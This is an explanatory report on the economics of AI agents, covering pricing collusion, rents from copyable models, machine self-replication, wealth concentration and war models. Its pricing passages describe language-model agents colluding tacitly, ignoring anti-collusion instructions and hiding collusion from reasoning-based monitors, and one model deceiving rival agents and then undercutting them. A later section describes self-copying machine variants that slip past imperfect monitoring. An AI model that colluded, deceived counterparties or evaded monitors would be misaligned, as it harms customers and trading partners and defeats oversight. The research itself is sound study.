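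If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one then cuts its price to $1.66, that seller earns about $41 in that period. If its rival responds by returning to the competitive price permanently, the seller that cut its price gains about $7 once and loses about $11 in every later period. Cutting the price is therefore unprofitable for a seller that values the next period's profit at more than 39% of the present one's. With n sellers of identical products, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or 50% for two sellers and 90% for ten, because a seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market instead of its share. Agents that change prices every hour easily meet these thresholds. They can sustain high prices, but they still have to arrive at them without talking to each other.

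In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to cooperate. Each program used Q-learning, which means it tried different prices, kept a running estimate of the profit from each, and gradually settled on the best. The programs learned to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own before gradually returning to the high price. Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting a simpler cause, which is that such programs stop trying low prices too early, and that prices fall if they have to keep experimenting.

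Language models don't need such long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which models told only to seek profit reached high prices. The models tended to raise or cut their prices after a rival did the same. When the researchers inserted text expressing concern about a price war into the models' reasoning, prices rose, which suggests that such reasoning helps cause the high prices.

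In the market with the $1.47 competitive price, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 started near that price and averaged $1.67 over 300 periods. It earned 44% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Telling it to avoid collusion raised the average price to $1.90 and lowered profits, although GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. Reading the model's reasoning did not help to detect collusion. Researchers could move its behavior from almost fully competitive to strongly collusive by altering its internal activity, but an AI judge's estimate of collusion, based on the written reasoning, stayed between 32% and 34%.

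Some differences between agents weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested various combinations of agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
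| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Unequal patience or data made high prices harder to maintain, but unequal ability did not. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

How an owner sets up an agent also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs end up with prices near cost in such a market, though some need millions of rounds. Language models that were given all past prices and set a new price each round kept prices high. Models that were given only summaries of their own profits, and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds, moved towards cost. Against slow learning programs, language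 models earned more because they adapted faster, but this advantage largely disappeared against programs that also learned from the rival's prices.

Open agreements can be less stable than unspoken ones. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a July 2026 competition run by Andon Labs in which models could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals to sell drinks that cost $1.50 for no less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14 itself (Reece, 2026). Andon Labs found no collusion among the newer models it tested in September.

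Sellers that collude successfully have the market power of a single seller. In the previous section's example, five sellers that learn to act together can raise the price of a job from $5 to the monopoly price of $11, while the Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays at 2,000 points, the same as for five independent firms. Collusion can keep a weak seller in business because the others don't try to take its customers. Market shares then stay fairly equal, while income moves from customers to all the sellers. The high profits may attract new sellers, which makes the collusion harder to sustain.

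Written bans may do little to prevent this. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents choose how much of several goods to produce. Severe collusion, in which the agents divided the goods between them, occurred in 50% of runs. A written prohibition made no reliable difference, but published rules with automatic penalties reduced severe collusion to 5.6% of runs.

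### Could a superior agent find no customers?

The bargaining experiments suggest that strong agents profit from trading with weak ones. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy in which a far superior agent would not trade with weaker ones.

A fixed amount of money circulates in their model. In each round, every agent spends part of its money on other agents' products and the rest on its own work, and keeps whatever it spends on its own work. Suppose agent A gets a benefit of a from each dollar it spends on itself and b from each dollar it spends with agent B. If A spends a fraction p of its money with B, and B spends a fraction q with A, then in the long run A holds q/(p + q) of all the money. Its benefit per round is

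V = q/(p + q) · [p·b + (1 − p)·a]

Suppose B spends everything with A. If A also spends everything with B, each holds half the money and A's benefit is b/2. If A buys nothing, it ends up with all the money and a benefit of a. Buying from B is worthwhile only if b is at least twice a. If a is 1 and b is 1.8, A refuses to buy even though B's products are 80% better. The same condition applies to B, so trade requires each agent to at least double the other's benefit per dollar. Even then, not trading is also an equilibrium, because an agent eventually runs out of money if it buys from a partner that never buys from it.

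Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people. Everyone, including the AI agents, gets more per dollar from the AI agents than from the people. The AI agents therefore never buy from the people, and a person who bought from them would go broke. In every equilibrium, each group trades only within itself, so the people get no benefit from the AI agents.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the benefit per dollar is fixed, so people cannot make their work more attractive by charging less. Suppose an AI agent can produce 100 designs or 20 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 designs for each repair, while the person gives up only half a design. Both gain if the person trades one repair for two of the AI's designs. Economists call this comparative advantage. These gains require the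 AI's time to be scarce, and cheap copies of the AI could push the price of human work very low.

The model also assumes that agents never change how they divide their spending and care only about their long-run average benefit, so an agent that will run out of money in fifty years is as badly off as one that will run out next month. An agent with ordinary impatience would buy good products for much smaller gains. Cai and colleagues name impatience and a growing money supply as topics for future work.

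Another example is more plausible. An agent can get a benefit of 9.8 per dollar from one supplier or 1 per dollar from another. The first supplier spends 1% of its money with the agent, while the second spends half. If the agent buys only from the second supplier, it holds 27% of all the money instead of 3%, which just makes up for the worse products. Real customers of AI agents will similarly need something to sell or another source of income, such as ownership.

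### Do small advantages add up or multiply?

Suppose two traders start with $100 each, and one has an agent that earns 5% on every deal while the other's earns 4%. If both put all their money into each new deal, the first trader has 2.6 times as much as the second after 100 deals and about 120 times as much after 500. If good opportunities are limited and each deal can use only $100, the first trader has $600 after 100 deals and the second has $500, and the ratio never exceeds 1.25. In the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^p, where y is a trader's wealth, reinvesting everything corresponds to p = 1 and the $100 limit corresponds to p = 0.

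The market experiments are closer to the case with limited opportunities. Participants in Project Deal took their purchases home, and a vending machine can serve only the people who walk past it. An agent that trades in large financial markets could reinvest for much longer, but fewer partners would accept its prices as it grew.

For households, the effect could build up through savings. Suppose a household earns $100, spends $90 and saves $10. If its weak agent pays 2% more for the same goods, the household saves only $8.20, or 18% less, and falls further behind households with stronger agents every year.

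A user who notices such losses can switch to a better agent, but the participants in Project Deal did not notice. Outside options can protect even a user who doesn't notice. An agent that compares ten sellers needs little bargaining skill to pay a competitive price, unless it accepts the first offer, as the models in *Magentic Marketplace* did, or the sellers' agents collude.

The developer of the better agent may get much of the gain. If having that agent is worth about $2.50 a deal, as in Project Deal, a developer without close rivals could charge $2 a deal for it. A buyer and a seller would each gain by paying, whatever the other did. If both paid, the item would sell for about the same price as if neither had, and the developer would earn $4.

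## Who receives the income when AI agents can be copied

A developer can charge, say, $2 a deal for a better bargaining agent only while no rival sells an equally good one. Once several do, competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the agent. Human experts can stay expensive for decades because training more of them takes years, but a developer with spare chips can start another copy of an agent within minutes. Even an agent that does excellent work may therefore make almost no profit for its owner.

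### Where the rent goes

Suppose an agent needs a chip that costs $6 a day to build and maintain, plus $4 a day of electricity. Customers would hire 3 million agents at $10 a day, 1.5 million at $55, or 1 million at $70.

| What is scarce | Agents at work | Price per day | Rent per agent per day | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 million | $10 | $0 | Nobody |
| Chips, with enough for 1 million agents | 1 million | $70 | $60 | Chip owners |
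| Electricity, with enough for 1 million agents | 1 million | $70 | $60 | Power producers |
| Model weights, with a single owner | 1.5 million | $55 | $45 | The developer |

When chips are scarce, customers bid the price of an agent up to $70. Developers with equally good agents then bid against one another for chips until the chip owners collect the whole $60. A developer earns rent only if it owns weights (the trained parameters of a model) that nobody can match. If its model is merely better than the others, it can charge only for the difference in quality.

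Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to people. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work and that computing power keeps growing. No employer will then pay a person more than it would cost to replace them:

highest wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do the person's work

Some jobs may remain entirely human, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but they pay even less than this maximum. If they paid more, employers would automate them. Labor's share of all income is then at most

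human computing power / (human + machine computing power)

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, or about 8 × 10^27 for 8 billion people. Once machines can perform 100 times that total, labor receives at most about 1% of income, and owners of computing power receive nearly all the rest.

Total wages would still be higher than before AI. Restrepo argues that workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. The argument holds only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, its workers have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both.

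### Copied minds

Robin Hanson worked out an early version of this argument for human minds. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagines that people learn to copy a brain into software before they can design an equally capable AI. He calls such a copy an upload.

In his example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer considers letting someone pay for a second copy of her. She agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living on the wages left after it repays the loan for its hardware. She keeps agreeing to more copies as long as wages stay above that minimum. A few such lawyers are enough to push the wage for all contract lawyers close to the lowest that any of them accepts. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working may be copies of one person.

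Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage of a copied mind:

wage = hardware rent + training cost per copy + premium needed to get two capable minds to compete

Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour, training costs $10 million and each copy works for 10,000 hours. Training adds $10 to the hourly wage if there are 100 copies, but only a tenth of a cent if there are a million.

This outcome requires cheap copying, lenders who will pay for it, no effective ban, and enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. Hanson notes that copies of one person might agree to limit their own numbers to recover the cost of their training. A developer with exclusive weights can likewise limit how many copies of its agent run, but it would lose this control if someone stole the weights and sold copies.

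An upload may refuse to work if its life would be too unpleasant. An AI agent with no such preferences will work for its running cost, so wages could fall further than in Hanson's example.

Hanson expects total wealth to rise even as wages fall, because the economy would have many more workers. Someone who owned an equal fraction of every kind of asset, including firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer, but someone with only their labor to sell would lose. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that he and Hanson came to agree almost completely on this point. Both expected wages to fall to subsistence for people and machines alike, though people, by then a tiny minority, might still consume far more than subsistence.

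### Competing with machines for land and energy

A machine may cost less to run than a person needs to live on. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, examines this danger by describing people and machines in the same terms. Both use resources, such as food or electricity, to maintain themselves or multiply, and both supply labor. His model also includes a factor that nobody can produce more of, such as land or energy.

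Suppose machines can do all human work, labor of both kinds receives 70% of income, and owners of land receive 30%. The wage for a day's work is then proportional to

(land / total labor)^0.3

Suppose the wage starts at $100 a day, a machine costs $10 a day to run, and a person needs $30 a day to live. Owners add machines until the wage falls to $10. By then, total labor has grown about 2,150-fold, while output and the income from land have grown about 215-fold. Landowners are extremely rich, and people who depend on wages cannot survive without help.

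The size of the effect depends heavily on the fixed factor's share of income. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that natural resources now receive only about 5% of world income. If that share stayed constant, total labor would have to grow 10^20-fold to reduce wages to a tenth of their current level. They expect the share to rise eventually, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time.

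Korinek uses an "absorption frontier" to describe the largest combinations of people and machines that the economy can permanently support. When machines are unproductive, every machine takes resources away from people. More productive machines can let the economy support more people as well. The economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls its resources. AI agents could gain resources legally, by starting with some and accumulating more, or through trickery and force. Computer viruses already use computing power without the owners' permission.

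An agent can absorb resources without owning them. According to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, Korinek regards companies such as Google and Facebook as the clearest present-day examples of artificially intelligent agents, because they devote growing resources to improving themselves. Technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. Their shareholders can still ask for dividends rather than reinvestment. But Korinek shows that an economy of machines producing only for one another is possible. To keep people from being priced out, he suggests guaranteed subsistence incomes or property reserved for humans.

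### Machines that make more machines

Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a hypothetical economy in which one company makes steel and another makes mining robots, each selling only to the other. The essay argues that this is unlikely to happen except by accident, because the first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to companies that sold to people.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) show how small copying errors could lead to that outcome even though people own all the firms. Each firm buys one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software determines how much of its output is new machines and how much is consumer goods. Machines wear out after one period, and every new machine runs the same software as the one that made it. The supply of electricity is fixed, so each additional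 machine adds less to output.

In an invented example, H million machines produce 9H/(H + 1) million units of output, and each unit can be either a machine or a consumer good.

| Machines (millions) | Total output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 0 |

People do best with 2 million machines, each of which makes one replacement and two consumer goods. But an error might produce a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 1.9 consumer goods. If nobody can tell it apart from the others, it gets the same electricity, and the number of machines of its kind grows by 10% per generation while the number of original machines stays constant. Variants that copy themselves even faster can displace it in turn. The only stable outcome has 8 million machines that produce nothing except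 their own replacements. Electricity and machines are then worth nothing, so even the owners of scarce inputs have no income.

Market prices can prevent this if buyers can identify each machine's software perfectly. In the example, a consumer good sells for $1 and the electricity for one machine costs $2. A sound machine produces two consumer goods, so it exactly covers its electricity. The variant earns only $1.90 from its goods, so if buyers refuse to pay for its copies, its owner loses 10 cents by running it and switches it off. But if buyers pay the same for all machines even though they can tell them apart, the variant still spreads.

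Ely and Szentes prove that monitoring fails in the long run if it is even slightly imperfect. In their model, buyers observe how many copies a machine has made, plus a random error. Suppose they scrap all copies of any machine whose reading is higher than a sound machine's could be. A variant that makes h copies of itself then leaves, on average,

h × probability that its reading looks normal

If h is only slightly above 1, the variant almost always looks normal. Suppose the error follows a triangular distribution from -0.1 to 0.1, so large errors are less likely than small ones. A variant that makes 5% too many copies is detected 12.5% of the time and dies out. One that makes 1% too many is detected only 0.5% of the time and spreads by about 0.5% per generation.

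More accurate monitoring does slow the process considerably. If the largest possible error is 0.1, the 1% variant, starting as one machine in a million, takes about 2,800 generations to become as common as the sound machines. If the largest possible error is 0.01, the fastest-spreading variant takes about 276,000. Ely and Szentes study only which outcome is stable, so their theorem gives the same result in both cases.

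The proof also requires errors to become steadily rarer as they approach the maximum. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the 1% variant would be detected 5% of the time, and scrapping would eliminate it and every other fast copier.

A more practical safeguard would be to prevent machines from passing on their own software. If every factory installed a verified master copy on new machines, a variant could still make too many machines, but they would run the verified software. It is easy to check that two pieces of software are identical, but this check would be much less useful if AI systems designed their own successors, because the new software would be meant to differ from the old.

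*The Selfish Machine* similarly argues that people choose which AI systems to develop and can select for obedience, as breeders do with animals, so even ruthless competition need not favor selfish systems. It accepts that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

### Will AI make firms larger or smaller?

Competition lowers the price of copied work only if the copies have separate owners, and AI may change how many firms there are. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organizing one more activity inside it costs as much as buying the result from someone else.

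Suppose the cost of coordinating another activity inside a firm rises by $1 with each activity the firm already has, while arranging an outside contract costs $100. The firm stops growing at about 100 activities. If AI cuts the cost of internal coordination by 90%, the firm grows to about 1,000 activities, whereas the same cut to the cost of contracts shrinks it to about 10. If both costs fall by 90%, the firm's size doesn't change.

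Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect giant firms. Human limits make large firms hard to run: managers can absorb only so much information, and employees may shirk or know things they cannot explain to others. AI agents can pass information to one another almost instantly, and an improvement to one can be copied to all. Agents may also learn from the work they do, so a firm with more work gets better agents. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms can merge or split as AI makes it cheaper to keep different skills together. At a certain point in the model, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. These firms need not have market power, since several of them could compete in every industry.

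AI agents also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. In a conference presentation of *The Coasean Singularity?*, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) pointed out that many of the costs of using a market are labor costs. Someone has to find suppliers, compare offers and write contracts. In the later paper, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) conclude that agents reduce the costs of search, communication and contracting but can also cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. For example, if every buyer's agent can ask a thousand suppliers for a quote for free, each supplier may receive more requests than it can answer.

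Agents of different firms have reasons to deceive each other that copies of one agent with one owner mostly lack. This gives coordination within a firm an advantage that low contracting costs cannot entirely remove, though reliable ways to verify what an outside agent says would reduce it.

Firm size does not determine who gets the income, though. If a thousand small firms all rent the same exclusive model, they may have to hand most of their profits to its developer. The profits of a single very large firm may be spread among millions of shareholders.

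### How reinvestment changes shares

Owners' shares can diverge even if they all have equally good agents and growth never accelerates. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year. One reinvests 60% of the income and the other reinvests 50%, so their wealth grows at 12% and 10% a year. After t years, the ratio between them is

(1.12 / 1.10)^t

After 50 years, the first owner has 2.5 times as much as the second. After a century, the ratio is 6.1, and the first owner has 86% of their combined wealth. The gap widens sooner when growth is faster. If both owners earned 200% a year and reinvested the same fractions as before, the ratio would reach 6.1 in about 19 years.

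In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that differences of this kind tend to concentrate wealth over generations. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulated machines, the shortage of workers lowered returns on capital and raised wages, which limited inequality. Machines that can replace workers would remove this limit.

Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1%. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, income inequality would be extreme but stable. They expect inequality to keep growing because the rich save more and have better investment opportunities. The share of American corporate capital in privately held companies, in which most people cannot invest, has risen from 8% in 2000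 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine their underused labor with imported machines and know-how.

### Which investors survive?

Attitudes to risk also affect how fast wealth grows. For example, a bet might win 60% of the time and pay as much as the investor stakes. An investor who stakes half his wealth each time has the highest average return of the three in this table, but his wealth will almost certainly shrink towards zero.

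| Share of wealth staked on each bet | Average return per bet | Typical long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |

Staking 20% gives the fastest long-run growth. It is the stake given by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel explain that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. Hanson expected similar selection among uploads, because lineages that grow faster in the long run can pay for more copies.

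Lawrence Blume and David Easley developed the economics of this "market selection". In 1992 they showed that when all traders save at the same rate, the market favors those who follow the Kelly rule and have accurate beliefs. In 2006 they let traders choose how much to save, in an economy of limited size where people can trade every risk. Attitudes to risk no longer decide who survives. Almost everything eventually goes to the trader with the highest value of

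ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor measures patience, and the error measures how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose one trader values consumption next year at 97% of consumption this year but thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. Another values it at 96% and knows the coin is fair. If they can bet on one toss a year, the first trader gains about 0.010 from patience but loses 0.020 from the mistaken belief, so the second eventually gets nearly everything.

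AI advisers could make people's beliefs more similar. Trammell and Patel expect the best advice to be available to anyone who can pay for it, which would leave starting wealth, patience and risk-taking as the main differences between owners. They add that owners may try to restrict their heirs' spending, for example through trusts, because a family that spent its capital would have no wages to rebuild it with.

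### Does labor's share have to vanish?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labor's share of income falls to zero only in two extreme cases, when machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything or when capital grows forever. Capital can grow forever only if new capital always earns enough to cover depreciation and reward savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, new hardware must keep earning more than 33% a year, however much already exists. If a shortage of land or energy pushes the return below that level, accumulation stops, and capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

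Much of that 30% comes from obsolescence rather than physical wear. A better chip makes the old one less valuable, but it also lets the next dollar of savings buy more computing power. Rapid progress therefore hurts existing owners but doesn't necessarily stop capital accumulation.

Ownership can also become concentrated while labor still earns a substantial share of income. Suppose growth ends and the return after depreciation settles at 3%, the minimum that the most patient owners accept. Owners who require 5% gradually sell their assets to fund spending, and the most patient owners buy them.

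Albrecht also objects to the progressive worldwide tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose to limit inequality. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means that firms must pay 10% for capital. Firms then use less equipment per worker, which lowers wages. Worldwide coordination would keep capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but still consider it worthwhile. Albrecht's objection matters most during the transition, while many people still live on wages. Once wages are a negligible part of income, people lose little from lower wages compared with what they could receive from the tax.

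Both sides assume that people will continue to own the capital. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay disputes this, arguing that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that AI systems understand better than human investors do. Korinek lists greater patience as one way AI agents could accumulate resources within the existing system of property rights. In the earlier example, if an agent owned its earnings and reinvested all of them, its wealth would grow at 20% a year. After a century, the ratio of its wealth to that of the owner who reinvests 60% would have grown about a thousandfold.

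## When economic share becomes coercive power

An owner with a thousand times as much wealth as anyone else is powerful only as long as others respect its property. The market models in the previous sections assume that they do. A government can usually make people respect property on its own territory, but a company stronger than its government could ignore the courts. Between countries, no court can force a strong one to keep its promises to a weak one. Economists and political scientists have other models for rivals who can seize property as well as trade.

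### Producing or fighting

In the late 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer described rivals who divide their resources between production and fighting. They then split everything they have produced, in proportions that depend on their fighting efforts z₁ and z₂. With the contest function from the patent races, the first rival gets

income = z₁^m / (z₁^m + z₂^m) · (total resources − z₁ − z₂)

Fighting here means any effort to take or protect resources. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) includes lawsuits, strikes and redistributive politics. *Economics of Conflict* (2006) points out that rivals need not use their weapons, since arms also serve as a bargaining tool and a deterrent.

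Suppose the rivals start with 60 and 40, and the decisiveness m is 1. Under the formulas in Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, each puts 25 into fighting. They produce 35 and 15, and each takes half of the total of 50, so the richer rival ends up no better off than the poorer one. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) explains that poorer contenders have a reason to invest relatively more in conflict, and uses this to account for political redistribution from rich to poor.

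The poorer rival catches up in this example, but it would have had 40 if both sides had respected each other's property. It gains from fighting in absolute terms only if the richer rival starts with more than three times as much. If they start with 90 and 10, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and ends up with about 22, while the richer side ends up with about 47.

High decisiveness (m) reverses the paradox. With starting resources of 60 and 40, the richer rival's share of income rises above 60% once m exceeds about 6. When m is 10, the rivals use 84% of their resources for fighting, and the richer one gets 72% of what remains.

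The paradox also depends on both sides being equally good at fighting, however unequal their wealth. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* drop this assumption for a contest over an outside prize. If the prize is worth 100 and the rivals are equally effective, each gains 25 after paying for its effort. If the leader's effort is three times as effective as the follower's, the leader gains 56 and the follower 6. A leader in AI might well have such an advantage, because it could use its income to buy better weapons as well as more of them.

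*The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) finds that the paradox holds for conflict within groups but not between them. If so, people without AI wealth might win a larger share through their own country's politics, while a poor country could not count on the same effect against a rich one.

### When several powers can last

A rival can use what it wins in one contest to fight the next. Suppose total resources stay fixed and both rivals always commit the same fraction of what they have. The ratio of the leader's resources to the follower's is then raised to the power m in every round. The table shows the leader's share.

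| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 53% | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 51% | 60% | 96% |

The dividing line here is m = 1, just as it is an exponent of 1 in the growth law. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) reaches a similar condition for anarchy, meaning a system where participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and every participant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

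The follower can also commit a larger fraction of its resources than the leader does. If m is 0.5 and the follower's fraction is always twice the leader's, it ends up with two thirds of the total. If m is 2, a fraction about 22% larger than the leader's just holds the split at 60/40. If the follower commits less than that, it eventually loses everything, and if it commits more, the leader does. High decisiveness therefore eliminates one of the two, but it can be the one that started ahead.

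Hirshleifer's second condition, that each rival has enough income to survive, matters because rivals use up more resources fighting when contests are more decisive. In the one-off model where the rivals start with 60 and 40 units of resources, each rival's income is 33 if the decisiveness parameter m is 0.5, 25 if m is 1 and 17 if m is 2. A rival that needs 30 to survive can last only in the first case. AI agents that need less income than people to keep running could survive conflicts that people could not.

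Nuclear weapons keep the decisiveness of conflict low today, because even a much weaker state can inflict unbearable damage on an attacker. According to Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to change this through better missile defense, coordinated drone swarms and cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. People who expect AI to replace workers without overturning military power reject this prediction. The two camps in effect assume different values of the decisiveness parameter m, and no conflict between AI powers has occurred from which to estimate it.

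If one power won, the others might get very little. In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, David Levine and Salvatore Modica model societies that evolve through conflict. When outsiders have little influence, one society tends to dominate, and in a simple example it sets inefficiently high taxes and leaves its people badly off. A later model, *Survival of the weakest*, also allows for a lasting balance of power. In that model, innovation does best when the balance is between societies with inclusive institutions.

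### Why fast growth can start a war

War destroys resources, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one.

One of his answers is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining the Japanese war plan would have made it less likely to work. A country with a secret AI capability would face the same difficulty.

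Fearon's other answer is that a rising power cannot promise to stay generous. Suppose two countries divide an income of 1 each year and value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so that all present and future income is worth 10. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each country the equivalent of 0.1 a year. If the declining country has a 0.6 chance of winning now, it values fighting now at 10 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5.

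If it waits, the most it can get this year is the entire income of 1. From next year, the rising country will offer it just enough to prevent a war. If q is the declining country's chance of winning by then,

value of waiting = 1 + 9 × (q − 0.1)

The declining country attacks if q is below about 0.54, so a drop of six percentage points in a single year is enough to cause a war. For example, if q is 0.1, waiting is worth only 1 and the country attacks, but if q is 0.55, waiting is worth 5.05 and it stays at peace.

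Both countries would prefer a permanent 55/45 split, worth 5.5 and 4.5, to a war worth 5 and 3. But once q falls to 0.1, the rising country can take everything and its rival cannot gain by fighting. Fearon emphasizes that the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It may do so even if it does not expect to be attacked and both countries agree about who is stronger. German leaders accepted the risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian power.

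Powell (2006) generalizes the argument by showing that bargaining must fail if power shifts within one period by more than the surplus from avoiding a fight. In the example, peace saves the two countries a combined 2. If q falls to 0.1, the value of war to the rising country increases from 3 now to 8 next year, or 7.2 after discounting. This shift of 4.2 exceeds the surplus of 2, so no credible offer can prevent the war. Under Powell's condition, war is unavoidable if q falls below about 0.34. Between 0.34 and 0.54, the outcome depends on which country can claim the savings from peace.

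The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the declining country's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten yearly steps of 0.05, the rising country can compensate it each year out of that year's income, and there is no war. The compensation takes about 95% of income in the first year and less later. If the whole drop comes in one year, a single year's income cannot cover the compensation.

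Patience makes war more likely. If both countries value next year's income at 0.99 of this year's, the declining one will fight to avoid losing just over half a percentage point in a year. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) finds more generally that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause wars, sometimes only after a delay. Korinek thought AI agents might be more patient than people. If so, they could be quicker to attack a rising rival.

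Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid economic shifts have been "exceedingly rare". Past experience is therefore a poor guide to a world in which one bloc's income pulls far ahead within a few years, as it does in many of Sytsma's simulations. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that the risk of war in that period is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem.

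An advantage from striking first makes agreement harder still. Suppose a country has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if its rival attacks first, and fighting would cost each side 10% of the total. The country will accept any share above 50%, and its rival will concede up to 55%, so a deal is possible. If cyberweapons raise the first figure to 70% and lower the second to 40%, the country demands at least 60% and its rival concedes at most 50%, so no share is acceptable to both. Fearon doubts that this effect alone often starts wars, but a first-strike advantage leaves less room to settle other disputes.

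### Losing everything without a war

Countries may also bargain over the source of their power. Suppose a country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the world's computing power, and the leader can demand more of that computing power each year. Powell describes a later result by Fearon that the follower never fights, even though every concession weakens it, provided the chance of winning changes smoothly with each concession. Each year, the leader demands the most it can without making fighting better for the follower than giving in.

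With the costs and discount factor of the earlier example, the leader gains one percentage point a year. Its share grows from 60% to 90% in thirty years, and by then the follower expects nothing from a war and the leader can take the rest. So peace between two powers doesn't mean that both will keep their shares.

### Alliances, threats and limits

Weaker powers can try to stop a leader by joining forces. Suppose three rivals hold shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, and m is 2. If all three compete separately, the leader gets 46% in the next round. If the two weaker rivals pool their shares, the leader gets 31%. Pooling helps them because m is above 1. If m were 0.5, pooling would reduce their combined share in the next round from 63% to 55%.

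The alliance has to form early, because if the three compete separately for two rounds, the leader has 58% and the other two combined can no longer match it. But each ally would like the other to carry most of the burden, and the weaker one has reason to worry about what happens after they win, because the stronger would get 66% in a later contest between the two. A bloc of 51 people out of 100 could later split again in much the same way.

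Rivals can also threaten the leader's AI projects directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to use cyberattacks, or if necessary bomb data centers, to sabotage any project that might give one country control over the rest. They argue that fear of sabotage would deter such projects, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

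The earlier example shows how the threat of an attack could give a rising country good reason to limit its growth. If the country lets its rival's chance fall to 0.1, it provokes a war and gets 3. If it limits its growth so that the chance falls only to 0.55, it keeps the peace and gets about 5.

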